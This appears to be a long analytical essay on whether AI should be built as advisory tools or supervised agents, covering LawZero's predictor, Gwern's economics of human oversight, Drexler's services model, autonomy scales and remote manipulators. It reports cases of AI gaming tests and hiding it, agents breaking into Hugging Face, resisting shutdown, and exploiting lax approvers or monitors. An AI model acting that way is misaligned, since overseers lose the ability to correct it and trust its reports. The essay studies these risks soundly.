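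The published results are much more modest. LawZero's research page lists one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used one of these kinds in training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. These findings are useful to know about current models, but they do not show that a Scientist AI would work, and the page lists no test of a trained one.

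LawZero's theorem is the main achievement of 2026. The announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The theorem supports a narrower claim about hidden goals in the predictor, and only if its assumptions hold. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that contain the predictor. It also cannot make up for missing evidence. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, a perfectly honest predictor may call it safe.

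LawZero also plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails while it develops the full design. Its researchers accept that these guardrails would be less reliable, because the models learned by imitating people.

### A predictor in a loop

The main objection is that a good predictor, like Karnofsky's tool, becomes an agent once somebody or something acts on its answers. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter imagined a model that only classifies chess moves by quality. If somebody plays its top-rated move each turn, the model becomes a chess player without being changed in any way.

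Another commenter replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about a particular outcome. If people plan to respond differently, the agent will change its output to reach the same outcome. An oracle gives the same answer whatever people intend to do with it, so people can ignore the answer without the oracle trying another approach. The critics answered that many users would follow its advice in obvious ways, such as asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it.

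The reply is right about the predictor, but the whole system can still be unsafe. Suppose a company's software repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to double profits, carries it out and reports the result. If disabling the off switch would help, a truthful answer will include that step, and the software will carry it out. The predictor needs no goal of its own for this to happen, because the company supplied one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and others, concedes that asking for plans could bring back such risks and describes how a user might build this loop deliberately or by accident.

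As a defence, Fornasiere and colleagues would surround the predictor with other controls. A second copy would check each answer for harm, and any goals would be kept in separate software that people can read and audit. They would also restrict access, and suggest that the public might be allowed to ask only factual questions, not questions about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

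Moving the goal out of the network and into readable code is an improvement, because an inspector can find a line of code much more easily than a goal spread across billions of numbers. But it protects people only if whoever runs the system keeps the checks in place. Someone who stole the predictor could leave them out, so the proposal also includes security measures, laws and treaties. LawZero is already researching agents built on the predictor, and people will be more tempted to build them if, as Gwern argues, agents also learn better than tools.

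### The work left for people

In scientific research, the Scientist AI would suggest the experiments expected to narrow down the theories most, and people would carry them out. A blood test can't help scientists choose between two theories of a disease if both predict the same result, so the AI would suggest a test for which they predict different results. Scientists would still choose the question and decide whether the experiment was worth doing.

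People would also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the designers, and admit that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. They do not need such a strong definition for the predictor, because its training does not reward it for getting around the definition. But if an agent behind the guardrail keeps proposing plans until one passes, it is in effect searching for harms that the definition missed.

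How much direct control people keep depends on how they use the Scientist AI. A person who consults it as an adviser still chooses every action. When used as a guardrail, it approves actions by itself and refers a case to a person only if its designers set it up to do so. The hospital administrator who used to approve each deletion would instead set the 1% threshold and decide what counts as harm, and might see only the cases that the guardrail could not settle.

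## The case that tools turn into agents

A hospital that lets a guardrail approve deletions saves time but gives up most of the decisions. Gwern, an independent writer on AI and statistics, expects people to make this trade almost everywhere. He makes two separate arguments in an essay that draws mainly on research from 2015 to 2019. The economic argument is that requiring a person to approve each action makes a system slower and more expensive. The argument about intelligence is that a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments will become smarter than one that can't. If only the economic argument holds, people who keep to tools will wait longer and pay more for equally good answers. If both hold, they will also get worse answers, including worse advice on how to make AI safe.

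### How much a person slows things down

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about jobs in which only some of the steps get faster. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and the person's step takes a share h of it. If engineers make the rest of the job s times faster, the whole job takes h + (1 − h)/s, so

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the term (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero. The speed-up approaches 1/h and can never exceed it.

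| Person's share of the time at the start | Speed-up if the machine is 10 times faster | Speed-up if it is 100 times faster | Limit | Person's share once the machine is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 99% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the program's speed.

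The right-hand column shows why the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. A firm gains almost no speed by removing a person whose work takes up 1% of the time a task needs. Once the machine is 100 times faster, that person's work takes up about half the time, and the firm could double its speed by removing them. It might then accept a replacement that is worse than the person in most respects. People are also expensive and hard to find. According to Gwern, the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

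The calculation leaves out any mistakes the person catches. Gwern thinks people catch fewer of these as the machine improves, as happened in computer-assisted chess. But he mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software ran up losses before anyone could work out what was wrong. Firms in that business can't have many people in the loop, so they accept the risk of losing money very quickly.

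### Working in parallel and approving in batches

Amdahl's law describes a single job in which the machine waits for the person. Suppose a programming task takes an hour, 54 minutes for the agent and 6 for the person who reviews its work. Someone who runs ten agents at staggered times can review one while the others work, and so finish ten tasks an hour. That is the most one reviewer can handle, because an hour holds only ten six-minute reviews. A second reviewer raises the limit to twenty. Parallel work can therefore keep increasing output if the tasks are independent and the employer will pay for more reviewers. It does not shorten any single task, so it would not help a trader who has to act before a rival does.

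Batch approval can reduce the time a person spends approving an agent's actions. Reading one plan that covers fifty actions may take far less time than answering fifty permission prompts. This works when people can judge the actions in advance, but not when the agent must choose each step based on the result of the last. Batch approval may also make people more attentive. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of single permission requests, although users probably rejected some of those plans because they were poorly designed, not because they were dangerous.

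Many programmers now run more than one agent at a time. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth in engagement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

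Companies have also run into the limit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' output rose by less because people still had to review the code. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Amdahl's law assumes that the human step takes a fixed amount of time, but here the agents made it longer. The reviewers were presumably finding faults, so a firm that dropped review would get its code sooner, but the code might be worse.

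Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. If the whole gain came from removing prompts, the prompts had been taking a fifth of the time, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. The true share may be lower, because people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. A 25% gain is enough to make a company switch, but it is much smaller than the tenfold gains in the table.

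### Choosing what to learn from

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are more informative than others. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. Researchers who test doses at random will need on the order of a thousand tests to find the threshold to within a milligram, while those who always test the midpoint of the remaining range will need ten.

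Gwern finds similar gains at every level of an AI system. Within a single computation, a neural network can focus on the relevant parts of its input or spend longer on a hard question. During training, it can select the examples it would learn most from. Another program can choose the network's structure. A system that acts in the world can also run experiments. For example, a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a tool trained on it would never learn to grip anything, whereas an agent could try its best guess, improve on it and try again.

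Data from human experts have gaps too, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. Go programs that learned only from human games could respond badly to sequences of moves so poor that no competent player would play them. An agent that had explored the resulting positions would have learned how to respond.

But this argument uses "action" for very different things. Nobody needs to approve a network's decision to look twice at part of an image. AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself, yet a person placed its stones on the board in matches. So a tool that only advises can still learn by trial and error, at least where a simulation can stand in for the world. Where it can't, people can carry out the experiments the tool suggests, as in Bengio's proposal. The tool would learn more slowly that way, which makes much of the argument about intelligence a version of the economic argument.

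Training a system on the effects of its own answers is a harder case. YouTube replaced a program that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to take account of the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes one of the new program's developers, who called it the largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". LawZero's rule of consequence invariance would forbid this kind of training, so a company that followed the rule would have given up a large commercial gain.

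YouTube's program had no more power to act than before, since it still only recommended videos and viewers still chose them. Gwern suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool, has changed in the same way. He argues that Google doubtless tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. Drivers who follow the directions also change the traffic that the program predicts. If he is right, a company can turn a tool into something like an agent while a person still makes every choice, and requiring human approval would not reveal the change.

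### Whether an agent can always act as a tool

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can decline to do anything except communicate, so it has all of a tool's options and some more. If T is the set of ways a tool can behave, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V measures performance, then

the highest V in A ≥ the highest V in T

because adding options can't lower a maximum.

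The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and a company may not get either. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and that it operates long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. The comparison also depends on training finding the best behaviour in the larger set, which is harder to search. And an agent usually learns when not to act by sometimes acting wrongly, which only loses a game in Go but could kill a patient in a hospital.

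Performance scores also leave out harm unless designers include it. Suppose the best tool scores 80 for performance and does 5 points of harm, while the best agent scores 90 and does 30. Training on performance alone selects the agent, although the tool is ahead by 75 to 60 once harm is subtracted. An agent trained on performance minus harm could do at least as well as the tool, because it could copy the tool, but this training would need a reliable measure of harm, which is also the weak point of Bengio's guardrail. Withholding the power to act requires no such measure, which is a good reason to do it when people can't say in advance what might go wrong.

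### When the best plan is to build an agent

A tool might recommend that its user turn it into an agent. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, imagines someone who asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence available. The tool is also one of that person's resources, and it may be cleverer than anyone they could hire. For almost any goal, the best plan could then be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." The plan might also be less explicit, such as copying the software into another system or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

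A tool can lead people to build agents even if it has no goals of its own. For example, a shopkeeper might ask a chatbot how to keep 5,000 prices in line with a competitor's. A good answer would be a short program that queries the chatbot every hour and posts the new prices. This advice is honest and useful, and a shopkeeper who follows it has built an agent.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would stop, just as Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains. Google Maps avoids the problem because it searches only among routes. Developers could restrict a more general tool by excluding every plan that gives software the power to act, but they would lose many of the plans that customers would pay for. Karnofsky's pause lets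 people refuse a plan that gives software this power, but they may well like the plan. Armstrong apparently accepted in the comments that he had only a toy example, and that finding out how far it generalises would be a much longer project.

### Long tasks and persistence

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues that AIs that succeed at long tasks also pursue goals persistently. A chess program can't list all its moves before the game, since each depends on the opponent's reply. A long engineering project has far more surprises. Either a person reports every development to the tool and carries out each answer, or the system follows events and responds to them itself. To finish the project, such a system must return to its goal whenever something gets in the way. Soares fears that it would treat a person trying to switch it off as another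 obstacle.

In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3* defines an AI as "wanting" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. *The Road to Wanting* explains why training might produce such behaviour. Fixed rules can fail when circumstances change. A thermostat with a jammed thermometer will run the heater for ever. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a wasp that left a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she went in to inspect it. Each time he moved the cricket, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times in total, though wasps from another colony adapted after two or three repetitions. A driver who has learned a map can cope with a closed road better than one who has memorised a list of turns. Training rewards whatever works across many problems, so Yudkowsky and Soares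 expect it to favour planning over fixed rules.

They also think this has started. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of the supplement, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025 that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Some users said it hid the cheating. Neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted this, so the behavior is good evidence that developers can't produce an obedient tool just by intending to. It is weaker evidence of a lasting goal, because a model can learn to pass tests by any available means without pursuing any goal after the test ends.

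The engineer Eric Drexler gives the best reply in *The Resource Frame* (2026). He argues that evolution favoured animals that kept themselves alive, while training favours whatever performs well on tasks, which do not include the system's own survival. He expects "responsive agency", in which an AI plans and overcomes obstacles to complete a task it is given but has no projects of its own. For large undertakings, he would use separate systems to draft plans, assess them, carry out limited parts and monitor the results, with people choosing among the plans. He accepts that models can pick up goal-directed behaviour from human writing and that some kinds of training could produce lasting goals, but he thinks designers can fix these problems.

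Drexler adds that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, whereas he needs to show only that some designs stay under control. This is logically fair, but a safe design protects people only if they use it, and according to the economic argument, many will choose something faster. Drexler disputes that prediction too. Gwern lists Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* as arguing that narrow tools will win economically.

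Soares and Drexler may be describing different kinds of persistence. An agent might work on a program for eight hours and get past dozens of errors, then drop the job when its user changes the instructions. That agent is persistent, but its user can still redirect it. The danger Soares describes requires an agent that keeps pursuing its original goal after the instructions change, and success on long tasks is not enough to show that an agent would do this.

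Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing. They put the same questions to each model at least thirty times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues measured how much of AI models' error came from bias, meaning the same wrong answer every time, and how much came from variance, meaning scattered wrong answers. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. In one family of models, larger versions made fewer mistakes, but on the hardest questions their mistakes were no more consistent and sometimes less so. The researchers therefore expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

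This counts against the idea that today's failures come from hidden goals, but it doesn't refute Soares, whose claim is about what an AI needs to succeed. The tasks had known right answers, and the leading models in the study date from 2025 and have since been surpassed. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts made the errors less erratic, and they expect other kinds of error correction to help. Developers have good reason to add these methods to agents that must work for days. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 must already have pursued an aim over many steps.

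### What happened from 2024 to 2026

The economic prediction has largely come true in software. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, and Johnston and colleagues report that its active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Within OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Both companies sell agents, but these figures are too large to be only marketing. They are much weaker evidence about fields where people can't test a change before using it or undo it afterwards.

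People have given up approving each step much faster than they have given up directing the work. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run for longer without approval but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Cursor reports that about a third of conversations with a single exchange led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with twelve or more. The share of those pull requests that teams accepted fell only from 67% to 59%. People may have had longer conversations about work they were more determined to finish, but there is no sign in these figures that the person has become useless. Truell and Asif, in *Meet the new Cursor*, write that agents now produce most of their company's code, and complain that engineers are "still micromanaging individual agents". It is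 not known whether agents will continue to need this supervision.

The evidence that agents are more intelligent than tools is mixed. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering, and the models do better when they have more room to think. This supports Gwern's view that a system gains from choosing how to use its computation. But the same models first learned from a fixed body of text, much as a tool would, and a reasoning model that only answers questions still benefits from reasoning at length. Nobody has yet run a fair test of the claim that tools must be less intelligent, which would give two systems equal computing power and let only one of them act in the world during training.

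Armstrong's scenario is also untested in its original form, because people didn't wait for a model to suggest it before they began wrapping models in software that acts. A commenter on his post had asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", which describes the past two years rather well. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, which began as an option for programmers, would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

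## The case for agents that work under supervision

Supporters of supervised agents think people can keep enough control without approving every action. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and want people to decide the goals, limits and exceptional cases while machines carry out the routine steps. For example, someone who turns on an agent's auto mode stops approving each command but still chooses the task, limits what the agent can access and interrupts it when something looks wrong. Engineers began dividing work this way in the 1960s, when they wanted to operate robot arms on the Moon.

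### Subgoals for a distant machine

A signal to the Moon and back takes about 2.6 seconds, and one to Mars and back takes at least 188, so an operator who steers every movement has to keep stopping to see what happened. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) preferred to split the work between the operator and computers rather than build a robot that could cope alone, as some engineers hoped to do. A computer beside the robot arm would work towards each subgoal the operator set, and the operator could still steer the arm directly if necessary. A second computer, beside the operator, would predict the arm's next movements so the operator could plan ahead without waiting for a signal.

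A subgoal can also save the machine a lot of work. Ferrell and Sheridan describe a gripper that has to move block A across a ten-by-ten grid without hitting a wall or block B. The gripper can be open or closed, and the gripper and the two blocks can each be in 100 positions. A program that considers every arrangement faces

2 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000 states.

If the operator tells it to move B aside and then move A, it has to solve two problems of 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 states each, which together take a fiftieth of the work. A modern AI could find that subgoal by itself, so this reason for keeping a person has become much weaker, though somebody still has to decide whether block A should move.

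Ferrell and Sheridan also describe a simulation by S. G. McCandlish, in which operators moved a block from one hole to another in as few commands as they could. After many hours of practice, they could leave parts of the task to automatic routines. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but the operators did worse on the parts they still controlled by hand. They apparently used the help to make the job easier, not to improve their scores. The screen went blank while a routine ran unless the operator asked to see it, and operators often asked when faults had made the routines unreliable.

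Ferrell and Sheridan expected direct control to be fastest when there was little delay, and thought longer delays would favour leaving more decisions to the machine. They sketched this relationship without measuring it. In experiments at Stanford Research Institute, Hill and Bliss found that supervisory control had an advantage both with a three-second delay and with none. The no-delay result matters for AI agents because they usually work on computers their users can reach instantly.

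### Ten levels and five roles

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Suppose an online shop's checkout is charging some customers twice. At level 1, a programmer does the whole repair. At level 2, the computer lists possible repairs. At level 3, it recommends one, and at level 4, it selects one that the programmer may or may not make. At level 5, it makes the repair if the programmer approves. At level 6, it announces the repair and makes it unless the programmer stops it.

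From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for a human. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides the programmer should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

The most important step is from level 5 to level 6, where a human in the loop becomes a human on the loop. If the programmer is asleep at level 5, the payment code stays unchanged and the shop keeps overcharging customers. At level 6, the computer changes the code with nobody watching. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out, which matters because people can't correct a mistake they never hear about.

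Engineers have since drawn up similar scales for driverless cars and surgical robots. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues based theirs on the user's role. They follow a single request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through five levels. The checkout repair would go like this:

| Level | User's role | How the repair happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer finds the fault and writes the repair, asking the agent to explain a function or finish a line |
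| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and split it. The agent writes tests while the programmer changes the payment code, and the programmer can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the repair, and asks for advice on matters such as how to treat customers who have already paid twice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work, stopping only when it needs a password or permission to release the new code |
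| 5 | Observer | The agent repairs and releases the code. The programmer can read its log and switch it off, but cannot redirect it |

When an agent asks its approver for permission to release code, it is at level 5 of the 1978 scale, but it was at level 7 or 8 for the dozens of edits it made beforehand. A single number for the whole agent is therefore a poor guide to who controls a particular action.

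Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. Testers would first leave the agent to work alone, then gradually add help until it completed enough of its tasks. An agent that really waits for approval should stall in the first round, because nobody is there to give it. The developer might have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, already uses the levels.

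Feng and colleagues define a "user" as a person or another AI, so an agent certified as needing an approver could run with no human involved. They worry that a bored human approver will agree to anything, and that an agent with its own goals could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposes limiting the scope of each system's task as well as its permissions. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One might translate documents and another design chips, while others develop new services. Together they could eventually do anything people wanted from AGI. Because an AI does not have to keep learning while it works, each system would be a fixed product that developers could test before release and replace later.

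Suppose a town wants a bridge. One service discusses the town's needs with the council, and another turns them into technical requirements. Others generate designs, simulate them and score the results. The council chooses among the highest-scoring designs. None of these services needs a goal for the town's future. Drexler expects that a service that spent effort on anything outside its task would perform worse, so developers would tend to discard it. He also thinks human oversight adds value in design work, because the council's reactions help establish what it wants.

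He expects machines to take over decisions that depend on speed, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. But he thinks leaders can keep control of strategy even under strong competition. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one by instinct. A strategy can also be planned slowly and still provide for fast action. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for an immediate counterstrike.

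This is a good answer to Gwern's argument about speed, since a person who revises a strategy once a year hardly delays anything. It is less convincing about quality, because if leaders usually do worse when they overrule the AI's recommendation, the successful ones will be those who always accept it, and their authority will be mostly formal. Drexler thinks leaders will still want to keep that authority unless they are confident that the AI shares their preferences. He also acknowledges that companies competing for customers may sell AI advice that is appealing but harmful.

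### Control without approving every step

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate about control concentrates too much on two extremes: leaving safety decisions to the AI and having a person review every action. They expect the second to fail in most settings, because the reviewer will either approve actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful competitor. They point to many methods between these extremes that engineers already use. For example, a circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the rule of "least privilege" gives a system access only to what its task requires.

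Suppose a shop's agent handles 2,000 refunds a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 67 hours. The shop could let the agent issue refunds but not change prices, and hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. Software could halt all refunds once the total passed a daily limit. An employee could then audit 100 refunds chosen at random, which would take a little over three hours. If each refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the audit includes at least one mistake is

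1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

so the shop would probably discover the problem within a few days. But if exactly one of the 2,000 refunds is wrong, the audit has only a 5% chance of including it. Audits work well for common, cheap mistakes. Against a rare and very expensive one, the shop has to rely on the delay and the daily limit.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) would classify the audit as oversight and the circuit breaker as control. It reserves "control" for the power to start, limit or stop an action, whereas oversight may involve only observing it. The shop needs both, because an audit protects people only if someone acts on the result.

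Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of monitoring AI and specifying what it should do. They expect companies to want this control because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be commercially worthwhile, but they also want regulation to reinforce it.

Their optimism depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who have AI to help them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of skills that could help someone misuse biology or chemistry. This is some evidence against the assumption but does not refute it, because the assumption is about experts who use AI themselves. The methods differ in how much they depend on the assumption. A daily limit on refunds works however clever the agent is, provided it can't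 get round the limit, but auditing works only if the auditor can recognise a bad refund.

### Whether limited parts stay limited

People who fear agents and people who expect them to outcompete the alternatives can both object that a collection of limited services may behave like one unlimited agent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

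Ngo doubted that all work can be divided neatly among services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Services could perhaps divide such work in ways that people don't understand, but then the council in the bridge example couldn't follow what the services passed to each other.

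Something also has to combine the services for each new task. An AI trained to do this would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow plans over long periods. If it acquired a goal, it could use every other service to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this AI into bounded services too, so they still disagree about whether the divided version could compete.

Ngo also worried that a chief executive might become unable to improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it. The company might then remove the executive and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. In his report, Drexler also calls for further study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among AI services.

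Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. Companies now run teams of agents with separate jobs, much as he described. But a single general model can fill every job, which fits Ngo's prediction that it would be more efficient to merge services that need the same abilities. Developers can still give each copy different permissions, but the copies are less useful for checking one another because a reviewer may have the same blind spots as the copy that wrote the plan.

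### One supervisor and thousands of agents

Even if every agent stays within its limits, there may be too many for a person to supervise. If the supervisor handles only the cases that agents refer, the number of agents one person can manage is

N = M / (a × r × t)

where M is the supervisor's working day in minutes, a is the number of actions each agent takes in a day, r is the share it refers, and t is the number of minutes needed to judge each one. With a 480-minute day, 200 actions per agent, 1% of them referred and one minute for each, one person can manage 240 agents. To manage 1,000, the agents would have to refer only about one action in 400. Even these figures are optimistic, because a fault in a system that all the agents use could make hundreds of them ask for help at once. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, writing about military networks, included information overload among ten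 challenges for human supervisors.

Referring fewer cases to their supervisors is safe only if agents refer the right ones. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners.

A partial solution is to take that choice away from the agent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Separate software can therefore let reversible actions through and hold the others for a person to review. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that saves changes to a code repository, where programmers can restore the old version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process.

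Sorting actions by reversibility can miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder and later make the folder public. Staff could undo either step, but they could not retrieve copies that strangers had already downloaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. That would remove the limit on how many agents can be supervised, but the Singapore Consensus warns that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight by AI. A manager could test an AI supervisor by planting 100 known faults among the agents' work and counting how many it reports. A score of 95 would be good evidence that it catches similar ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it would catch an agent trying to hide what it had done, especially if the supervisor could tell which faults the manager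 had planted.

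## What direct control costs: manipulators for radioactive work

Supervision spares people from commanding every action, which is more useful the more time and effort direct control takes. Since the late 1940s, nuclear workers have handled radioactive material with remote arms that copy their movements, and engineers have measured how much longer this takes than working by hand. Because people have controlled these arms directly for so long, the arms may also look like evidence that AI could stay under direct control.

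### Arms that copy the operator

Early nuclear workers used glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the wall, to avoid touching toxic material. When they began working with stronger radiation, they needed thicker shielding and more distance. *Force Feedback in Remote Tele-Manipulation* (Bicker, 1989) traces the progress from glove boxes to simple tongs and then to hot cells. A hot cell is a shielded room for radioactive material. The operator stands outside, looks in through a thick window and handles the material with a pair of mechanical arms.

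Raymond Goertz led the group at Argonne National Laboratory that developed these arms. As Goertz explains in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, an object can move in only six independent ways: along three directions and around three axes. A general-purpose arm needs all six motions, plus a grip. One of the group's arms from the late 1940s had a separate switch for each motion. It carried loads well, but its operators had to work by trial and error. The twist control even worked backwards once the gripper had swung round to the opposite side.

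The group did better with a leader arm that the operator moved and a follower arm that copied it, so the operator didn't have to think about seven separate controls. Martin and Hamel date the first mechanical pair to 1948. Steel tapes connected the two arms and carried force in both directions, so the operator could feel what the follower touched.

Goertz thought this force reflection essential because he saw manipulation as "a series of collisions". A gripper has to bump into an object before holding it, and an arm that does not yield on contact may break something. Yielding also helps with ordinary tasks such as turning a crank, whose handle can only move in a circle. A person's hand follows the circle because the handle pushes back.

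Mechanical arms could not move far from the wall they passed through. By 1954 Goertz had built an electric pair with force reflection, in which motors replaced the tapes. Jansen, Kress and colleagues (1991), in *Controller Design for a Teleoperator System with Dissimilar Kinematics and Force Feedback*, describe the method that almost all later industrial arms used. When an obstacle stops the follower and the operator keeps pushing, a gap opens between the positions of the two arms. The motors turn that gap into a push against the operator's hand. In its simplest form,

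force on the hand = k × (leader's position − follower's position)

where k is the stiffness of the link. If k is 2 newtons per millimetre, an operator who pushes the leader 5 millimetres too far feels 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. With a much smaller k the same mistake would be barely noticeable. Goertz found that a soft link made brief knocks hard to detect.

Since only a cable now connected the arms, the follower could ride on a vehicle or a crane. NASA's *Improved Electromechanical Master-Slave Manipulator* (1968) describes a later Argonne model that could lift 50 pounds and let the operator choose whether to feel all, half or a fifth of the load. The main limit on distance was how well the operator could see.

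### How much longer the work takes

The Aerospace Medical Laboratory compared one of Argonne's mechanical arms, the Model 8, with a person's bare hands. Goertz reported that the arm took 6 to 10 times as long, or about 8 times on average. He considered even this optimistic, because the testers had picked jobs that the arm could do, and a human hand could do many others that the arm would never finish.

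In 1984, Martin and Hamel gave figures for several kinds of control. The last column of the table applies them to a job that takes ten minutes by hand.

| Type of control | Time compared with direct human work | Time for a ten-minute job |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms with force reflection | 8 times | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| One arm with force reflection | 16 times | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Joystick, no force reflection | 60 to 80 times | 10 to 13 hours |
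| Switches, no force reflection | About 500 times | About 83 hours |

Force reflection explains only part of the difference, because an operator using switches also has to coordinate the joints one by one. The size of the difference is also uncertain, since Goertz estimated that copying arms were about ten times as fast as switches for most laboratory work, while the table implies about sixty times. The ratio presumably depends on the task. On either estimate, better controls made the work at least ten times faster and left every decision with the operator, so how much direct control slows the work depends heavily on design.

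An eightfold delay that is tolerable in one experiment can be ruinous for a whole facility. In the 1960s Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, wanted to run its Alternating Gradient Synchrotron, a particle accelerator, at a much higher intensity. Parts of the tunnel would then stay too radioactive for people to enter long after a shutdown. Flatau warned in *Proposed Remote Handling Methods for a Modified AGS* (1965) that work in hot laboratories took on average 10 to 20 times as long as it would by hand. Planned maintenance already used about 5% of the accelerator's available time, or 50 hours in every 1,000. If it slowed down as much as hot-laboratory work, those 50 hours would become 500 to 1,000, leaving at most half the time for experiments and possibly none.

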